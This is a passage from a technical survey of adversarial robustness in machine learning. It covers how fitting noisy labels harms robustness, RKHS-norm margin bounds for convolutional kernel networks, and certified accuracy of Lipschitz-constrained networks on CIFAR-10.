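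Yang and colleagues also cite Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), who found that a margin-type bound measured on trained neural networks increased with the sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter, and later Bartlett and Long, described settings in which no uniform convergence bound can explain why the trained model generalises.

### Mislabelled points within reach

These failures concern ordinary error. When a classifier has fitted a mislabelled point, an adversary can move nearby inputs to where the prediction is wrong. A large norm may then reflect a real weakness, even if ordinary error is low because few fresh inputs land exactly there.

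Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem about any classifier that fits every training label. Suppose k balls of radius ρ each contain inputs of only one class and together hold a share c of the distribution, with at least c/k in each ball. If each training label is flipped with probability p and

n ≥ (k/(pc))·ln(k/η),

then with probability at least 1 − η the adversarial error at budget 2ρ is at least c. The probability that a given ball contains no flipped training example is at most exp(−pcn/k), which is at most η/k. By the union bound, every ball probably contains one. Any other input in the ball lies within 2ρ of it, so the adversary can move the input there.

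For the hundred clusters, with equal shares, a radius of 0.05 and 1% of labels flipped, this means that about 76,000 training examples are enough to give a 95% probability that every cluster contains a flipped example. If every cluster does, any classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of 100% at a budget of 0.1.

With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, a classifier that fits the flipped labels exactly must have a norm of at least about 200. In each cluster its score has to change by 2 between feature vectors at most 0.1 apart, which requires a norm of 20, and the squares of these norms add up over the 100 nearly orthogonal clusters. No normalised margin then exceeds 0.005. The original classifier, which ignores the flipped labels, has a norm of 10, so in this example the larger norm correctly indicates the dangerous classifier. At a budget of 0.05 and a slack of 0.05, the original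 classifier's error bound is about 16%, of which one percentage point comes from the mislabelled examples.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on neural networks. They built a dataset by copying one image of a 0 and one of a 1 and adding random pixel noise to each copy, then trained networks until they fitted all 4,000 labels. When the pixel noise was strong, test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise while adversarial error rose sharply. Adversarial error also rose much faster than test error on the full MNIST dataset as they randomised more labels.

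They also suggested that adversarial training helps partly by keeping the network from fitting wrong labels. With 15% of MNIST labels randomised, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels. But if they used the full training set of 60,000 examples, 9,000 labels were randomised, and the network still fitted about eight in nine of them.

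### When the points are too far apart to matter

The theorem needs dense balls that contain a single class, and real data may have none. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Take any bounded region that holds a share μ of the distribution, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. Once

n ≥ (8N/(μp))·ln(2N/η),

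every classifier that fits the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4, with probability at least 1 − η.

In high dimensions, N is enormous. Covering all possible MNIST images for an l∞ budget of 0.2 takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. A better proof cannot remove this requirement for all distributions. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples while its adversarial error at any l2 budget below 1/4 tends to zero as d grows. The training points are so far apart that few inputs are near a mislabelled one. Noise can therefore raise the norm of a kernel classifier without a comparable rise in its adversarial error.

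Yet label noise harms networks at ordinary sample sizes. Paleka and Sanyal calculated that, if the explanation is that real images lie near a surface of much lower dimension, that surface would need a dimension below 2 to account for the results on CIFAR-10. They suggest instead that networks predict the wrong label over a wide region around each mislabelled example, although fitting the example requires that label only at a single point.

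Gaussian classifiers can do this too. Suppose the score near an isolated mislabelled example would otherwise be 1. Adding a bump of height −2 to fit the wrong label makes the score negative everywhere within 1.18σ of the example. An adversary with a budget of 0.1σ can move inputs into this region from up to 1.28σ from the example. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.28σ has more than 3,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1.18σ. So ordinary error can be tiny while adversarial error is substantial, depending on where the inputs lie.

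The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 with about 9% wrong labels. When the mistakes came from human annotators, the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random mistakes at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an adversary to exploit.

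### The slope that noise requires

When n points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting random labels requires slopes that grow at least like n^(1/d). For a Gaussian kernel, the RKHS norm grows exponentially in n^(1/d). Both increase because points with different labels get closer together, but the norm increases far more than the slopes require.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) summarises results by Bubeck, Sellke and others on neural networks that fit noisy data. Under conditions on the input distribution, such a network can have a bounded Lipschitz constant only if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data. These results bound the Lipschitz constant, not an RKHS norm, and a large slope somewhere does not show how many inputs are vulnerable.

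For linear models, the norm equals the Lipschitz constant, and fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even without noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this effect on robustness in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, for Gaussian inputs whose dimension grows in proportion to n. The adversary in their setting may change an input only in directions that do not affect the true output, so it exploits the part of the weight vector that lies along those directions.

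Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as examples. The smallest weight vector that fits the data has a component of 0.5 along the true vector and a component of length 0.5 perpendicular to it. Its mean squared error is 0.50 without an attack and 0.77 under an attack with ε = 0.4. Shrinking the vector by a fifth raises the error without an attack to 0.52 but lowers the error under attack to 0.73. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm, involves a similar trade-off.

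In one of the classification experiments, flipping some labels improved robustness. With enough flipped labels, the classifier could not fit the data with the required margins, so training no longer ended at the maximum-margin solution. The benefit came from not fitting the labels, which agrees with the other findings. A well-chosen norm penalty still did better than flipping labels.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make a linear model's adversarial risk grow without bound, even when the target function has a bounded Lipschitz constant. As Peng and Yang describe the result, this can happen while the ordinary risk still converges to its optimum.

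### More data can make robustness worse

Peng and Yang bound the adversarial risk without using the norm or the Lipschitz constant. Their result holds for every regression method that fits the data closely. They assume that the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly, the true function is smooth, and the observations have Gaussian noise. The risk is the expected largest squared difference between the prediction at a perturbed input and the true value at the original one.

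Without an adversary, some methods fit every observation exactly and still learn at the best possible rate. They follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and jump to the observed value only very close to each training point. An adversary can move the input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise. The number of training points within reach is of order nε^d. When nε^d is small, exact fitting adds an error of the same order. Once nε^d is of order 1 or more, the risk no longer tends to zero. When nε^d is large, the risk grows like log(nε^d), because the largest noise value within reach increases with the number of points. For a fixed ε, collecting more data therefore makes an exactly fitted model less robust.

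The damage disappears if the method may leave residuals of order √(log n), about the size of the largest noise value in the sample, so that it does not have to fit the noise. Peng and Yang illustrate this with 80 noisy observations of a cubic function between −2 and 2. At ε = 0.05, an average of two training points lie within ε of an input. An attack raised the median error from 0.07 to 0.16 for an ordinary smoothing method, and from 0.09 to 0.83 for a method that fits every observation exactly.

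## Deep networks, whose norm cannot be computed

For a kernel classifier, αᵀKα gives the squared norm directly, but training a deep network produces layers of weights instead of the coefficients α. Applying the margin bound to a deep network requires a kernel whose RKHS contains the network, a Lipschitz feature map for that kernel, and an upper bound on the network's norm in that RKHS. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) provided a version of each for convolutional networks.

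### A kernel built like a convolutional network

Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, passes the results through an activation function such as the ReLU, and usually averages over neighbouring positions, which is called pooling. Bietti and Mairal's kernel has the same structure, but a feature map takes the place of the weights and the activation. Each layer

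1. collects the patch around every position,
2. sends each patch z to a vector φ(z) in a Hilbert space, using the feature map of a small kernel on patches,
3. averages the vectors of neighbouring positions with Gaussian weights.

The next layer does the same to the resulting map of vectors. The final map is the feature vector Φ(x) of the image, and the kernel value of two images is the inner product of their final maps.

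The patch kernel is

k(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u),

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two patches. The function κ is a power series with non-negative coefficients bⱼ, scaled so that its value and its slope at u = 1 are both 1. Two examples are exp(u − 1) and 1/(2 − u). Since k(z, z) = ‖z‖², the map φ preserves lengths.

It is also non-expansive. Because the coefficients are non-negative, κ is nowhere steeper between −1 and 1 than at u = 1, where its slope is 1. Moving down from u = 1, κ therefore falls no faster than u does, so κ(u) ≥ u and k(z, z′) ≥ z·z′. Hence

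‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2k(z, z′) ≤ ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2z·z′ = ‖z − z′‖².

Collecting patches preserves lengths if one scales for their overlap, and averaging cannot increase distances, so the whole map Φ is non-expansive. Bietti and Mairal also prove that Φ has no Lipschitz constant below 1.

If κ has a slope above 1 at u = 1, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to the square root of that slope. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bietti and Mairal used a slope of 2.37, because slopes above 1 tend to give better classification. One such layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.54, and ten layers by at most about 74.

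### Networks inside the RKHS

A unit of a network has a weight vector g and turns a patch z into σ(g·z), where σ is the activation. Suppose σ has a power series with coefficients aⱼ. Then the RKHS of the patch kernel contains the function ‖z‖σ(g·z/‖z‖) if the sum

C²(‖g‖²) = Σⱼ (aⱼ²/bⱼ)‖g‖^(2j)

is finite, and the sum is an upper bound on the function's squared norm. To see why, take a patch of length 1. Its feature vector lists, for every j, all products of j coordinates of z, multiplied by √bⱼ. Pair it with the vector that lists the same products for g, multiplied by aⱼ/√bⱼ. The inner product is Σ aⱼ(g·z)^j, which is σ(g·z), and the second vector has squared length C²(‖g‖²).

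The extra factors of ‖z‖ make no difference for the ReLU, because max(0, g·z) already scales in proportion to z. But the ReLU has a corner at 0, so it has no power series there. Bietti and Mairal note that it lies outside these spaces and replace it with a smooth approximation. Stacking layers of these smooth units gives a convolutional network in the RKHS of the image kernel.

Approximating the ReLU more closely eventually requires a larger norm. If a sequence of functions in an RKHS has bounded norms and converges at every input, its limit is also in the RKHS. The ReLU is not in the RKHS, so the norms of any sequence of its functions that converges to the ReLU must grow without limit.

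Bietti and colleagues nevertheless train ordinary ReLU networks, "with the hope" that methods derived for the smooth version will work on the original. That is reasonable for a training method, but to certify the original network, one would also have to bound the difference between the two networks' scores on both clean and perturbed inputs, and add that bound to the margin threshold.

### Why the norm is out of reach

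Even for the smooth network, nobody knows how to compute the norm. The network is not given as a weighted sum of kernel functions, so there is no α to put into the formula. Evaluating the kernel also takes a lot of computation, because each layer needs inner products between patches at all pairs of positions, about a million pairs for two images of 32 by 32 pixels. A kernel matrix for 50,000 images has 1.25 billion distinct entries, so a single layer at full resolution would take about 10¹⁵ inner products. Bietti and Mairal used only two layers in their digit experiment to keep the exact kernel tractable. Mairal (2019) calls both the multilayer kernels and the network's norm intractable in his slides, *Invariance and Stability to Deformations of Deep Convolutional Representations*.

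The network's weights determine a vector w with f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, but other vectors can give the same function. The RKHS norm of f is the length of the shortest such vector, so the length of w is only an upper bound on the norm.

Replacing the network with a convolutional kernel network avoids this problem. This model projects each layer's feature vectors onto a finite-dimensional subspace spanned by the features of a few chosen anchor patches. Projection cannot increase distances, so the complete map remains non-expansive. A linear classifier on top of it has a weight vector of finite length, which can serve as the norm in the margin bound. The bound holds as stated only if the anchor patches were chosen independently of the training set.

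### Bounding the norm from below

The norm is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over vectors u of length at most 1, so, as before, the differences Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 give a lower bound:

‖f‖ ≥ ‖f‖_δ, where ‖f‖_δ is the largest value of f(x + δ) − f(x) over all x and all ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The Lipschitz constant of f is another lower bound. It equals the greatest length of the gradient, written ‖∇f‖.

The two lower bounds are equal over the whole input space. Multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies its feature vector, and therefore its score, by the same number, so we can rescale any two inputs to distance 1 without changing the ratio of score change to distance. In practice, Bietti and colleagues search only near images in the data, where the two bounds can differ and both may be well below the true maximum.

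Every successful attack also gives a lower bound on the norm. If a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the score from 5 to −5, the norm is at least 100. No number of failed attacks gives an upper bound.

Adding λ‖f‖_δ² to the average loss turns the first quantity into a training penalty. For each image in a small batch, Bietti and colleagues take five steps of gradient ascent to find a perturbation that changes the score as much as possible. They then adjust the weights to reduce the largest change in the batch. The penalty λ‖∇f‖² works the same way with the largest gradient. With several classes, they add the penalties for each class score.

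Neither penalty uses labels, so both can be computed on unlabelled images. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on perturbed labelled images. Its objective is also a lower approximation, because a perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖f‖ if the loss changes no faster than the score.

Small shifts and distortions of an image also move Φ(x) only a little, as Bietti and Mairal prove, so they provide further vectors u. On 300 MNIST digits, Bietti and colleagues obtained 94.2% test accuracy by penalising ordinary perturbations, 94.4% by penalising distortions, and 95.2% with both.

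### Bounding the norm from above

The upper bound follows the network from the first layer to the last. In the RKHS of a layer's patch kernel, each channel of that layer is a function with a norm. Let s be the sum of the squared norms of all the channels. The next layer first forms linear combinations of these functions. This multiplies s by at most ‖W‖², where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the greatest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Applying the activation then turns a total of s into at most C²(s). Repeating these steps gives

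‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² C²(‖Wₙ‖² C²( … ‖W₂‖² C²(‖W₁‖_F²) … )),

where w contains the weights of the final linear layer and ‖W₁‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights of the first. (For a layer with larger patches, ‖W‖² averages the squared spectral norms over the positions in the patch.) The right-hand side increases with every one of these norms. If the activations and patch kernels are linear, C²(s) = s and the bound on ‖f‖ is simply the product of the layers' norms.

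With other activations, the bound can be enormous. For example, if κ(u) = exp(u − 1) and the activation is the same function, then C²(s) = exp(s − 1). If every layer has norm 1, the bound on ‖f‖ is 1. If every norm is 1.1, the nested expression equals 1.2 after the first layer, then 1.6, 2.7, 9.3 and 27,000, and after the sixth layer it has more than 14,000 digits.

Even a plain product of spectral norms can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million. Bietti and Mairal acknowledge that their bound may be pessimistic, as others have found spectral-norm bounds to be, and that the actual RKHS norm may be smaller.

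Bietti and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared spectral norms. Alternatively, they limit every layer's spectral norm to τ. After each training step, they compute the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and reduce any above the limit to the limit. Training hardly reduced the loss when they imposed τ from the start, so they begin with a limit near 2τ and gradually lower it.

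These methods use the spectral norm of the table of filter weights, not that of the full convolution. A 3 by 3 convolution can stretch an image by up to three times the norm of its filter table, because each pixel appears in up to nine patches. Over eight such layers, the difference could reach a factor of 3^8, or 6,561. Limiting the norm of every filter table to 1 therefore does not guarantee that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

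### The 2019 experiments

Because the norm also controls complexity, penalising it should help a network learn from few examples. Bietti and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and on 102 protein-classification tasks with 100 sequences each. The table gives results without data augmentation. The protein score, averaged over 51 of the tasks, measures how well a network ranks members of a protein family above other proteins.

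| Regularisation | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 37.1% | 0.42 |
| Limit on spectral norms | 46.7% | 37.3% | 0.58 |
| Perturbation penalty | 45.1% | 43.7% | 0.58 |
| Both | 46.7% | 43.6% | 0.63 |

On the proteins, combining limits on the norm from both sides worked best. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were VGG-11 and ResNet-18 (convolutional networks with 11 and 18 layers), the combination did no better than the better of its two methods alone. Bietti and colleagues chose the settings for these runs using 10,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as they trained on. With 1,000 validation images, the combination did somewhat worse than the better single method on both networks.

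To test robustness, they trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) under an l2 budget. They varied the strength of each regulariser and plotted accuracy under attack against ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD and a related penalty on the gradient of the loss gave the highest accuracy under attack where ordinary accuracy was high. The perturbation penalty helped against large perturbations.

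Limiting the spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks, although it was the only approach aimed at an upper bound. Perhaps the limits that still allowed good accuracy were too loose to prevent steep changes near the images. Adding the limits to PGD training improved robustness to strong attacks but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one network and one kind of attack, and a stronger attack might have lowered the curves by different amounts.

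Bietti and colleagues also compared a lower quantity, ‖f‖_δ, with an upper one, the product of the spectral norms, for the trained networks. As they strengthened PGD training, ‖f‖_δ fell but the product rose. Under the perturbation and gradient penalties, the two stayed closer together. The PGD result fits their warning that training against input perturbations may let the norm grow, because separating whole balls around the training images can take a more complex function than separating the images alone.

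The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The true norm can lie anywhere above ‖f‖_δ, and the product can rise while the norm falls, as in the example of the two layers that cancel each other. Even a small gap between ‖f‖_δ and the product wouldn't determine the norm, because the product may not be an upper bound. It leaves out the nested function C² and uses filter tables instead of full convolutions.

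### The published margin plot

Bietti and colleagues write that the margin bound certifies test error against adversaries when the RKHS norm "can be well approximated", but that this is generally difficult to do. To illustrate the bound, they plot the distribution of normalised margins for networks trained with the gradient penalty, dividing the margins by ‖f‖_δ, computed on 1,000 training images, instead of by ‖f‖. Because ‖f‖_δ underestimates ‖f‖, positive margins look too large, so fewer examples fall below any given threshold and the bound read from the plot is too low.

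The error can be large. In the earlier example of a hundred clusters with a Gaussian kernel, the norm is 10 and every normalised margin is 0.1. Moving an input a distance of 1 from a cluster centre changes the score by at most 0.39, so the plot's method would estimate every normalised margin as 2.5. This estimate is 25 times too large, and it is impossible for a Gaussian kernel, whose normalised margins never exceed 1.

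The plot can still help compare training methods. Its curves were better for weak regularisation at small margins and for strong regularisation at large ones, and accuracy under weak and strong attacks followed the same pattern. However, a certificate requires an upper bound on ‖f‖.

### The complexity term on CIFAR-10

The complexity term depends on the norm and on B̄, the root mean square length of the training examples' feature vectors. In the convolutional kernel, only pooling changes the length of an image's representation, and pooling can only shorten it, so K(x, x) is at most ‖x‖². If we treat the two as equal, B̄ is the root mean square length of the images.

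For CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1, the three colour channels have means of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 and standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. The mean square of a coordinate is then 0.287, and with 3,072 coordinates B̄ is 29.7. For the 50,000 training images, the complexity term is

2B̄/(γ̄√n) = 2 · 29.7/(223.6 γ̄) ≈ 0.27/γ̄.

Reducing this term to 0.1 requires a normalised slack of 2.7. Most training images would then need normalised margins above 2.7, so no perturbation shorter than 2.7 could change their predictions. For comparison, the common budget of 8/255 per coordinate converts to an l2 length of 1.74.

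Subtracting the average colour from every pixel reduces B̄ to 13.9 and the complexity term to 0.12/γ̄, without changing the length of any perturbation. Strictly, the average should come from other data. With a slack of 1.2, the complexity term falls to 0.1.

Actual upper bounds on the norm give much smaller normalised margins. If the bound is 100 times the typical raw margin, the normalised margins are about 0.01. At a slack of 0.01, the complexity term is 12 with the centred images, and reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 700 million images. Any budget above 0.01 would also put the typical training example below the threshold.

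### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Certifying a single prediction takes much less than this. It requires only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, whether or not the network belongs to a convenient RKHS. Suppose the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L with respect to l2 distance. The difference between two scores then has constant at most √2·L, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of

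(top score − second score)/(√2·L).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses the same gap between scores to define the margin for such certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, notes that once L is known, a certificate requires only one evaluation of the network. It also notes that multiplying the layers' constants typically overestimates L, which makes the certified radius small.

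One remedy is to train the network to have a small Lipschitz constant and to estimate that constant more carefully. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) used a method of this kind to reduce the certified bound on the constant for CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. With the lower bound, certifying a radius of 0.5 still requires a gap of 9.6 between the top two scores.

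Another approach is to design the layers so that the product of their norms is a good estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which is also the product of their norms. Activations can still shorten vectors, but one weight matrix can no longer stretch a direction that a later one shrinks.

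*LipNeXt* (2026) compares several such networks on CIFAR-10. A network's certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. LOT, SLL and AOL are layer designs, and "extra data" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | No attack | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
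| LOT | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LOT, extra data | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| SLL, extra data | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |

These l2 budgets are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. *LipNeXt* presents a newer design that scales to a billion parameters. In its comparison without extra data, which covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it reports the best results on every measure except ε = 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where AOL, a design from 2022, remains ahead. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SLL with extra data certifies 47.6%, 36.6% and 27.0% at the three budgets.

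All these figures were measured on the test set, as in the held-out certification described earlier, rather than computed as bounds from the training set. With 10,000 test images, their sampling error is about one percentage point.

The same margins would give a poor training-set bound. Suppose, very favourably, that the RKHS norm of SLL with extra data were no larger than its Lipschitz constant, and that its margins on 50,000 training images were distributed like its test margins. Real training margins would probably be somewhat larger. At a slack of 108/255, 46.7% of the examples fall below the threshold even without an adversary. The complexity term for centred images adds 29 percentage points and the last term about 2, so the bound on the ordinary error is 78%, compared with a measured test error of 14.4%. A proper bound for ten classes would be larger, because this calculation treats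 the certified radius as the margin of a two-class problem.

A small Lipschitz constant cannot replace the RKHS norm in the complexity term either. Bietti and Mairal point out that the product of spectral norms limits how much a ReLU network's score can change but does not directly bound its generalisation error. Generalisation bounds that use this product multiply it by a sum of other matrix norms over the layers, and this sum can grow with the number of parameters.
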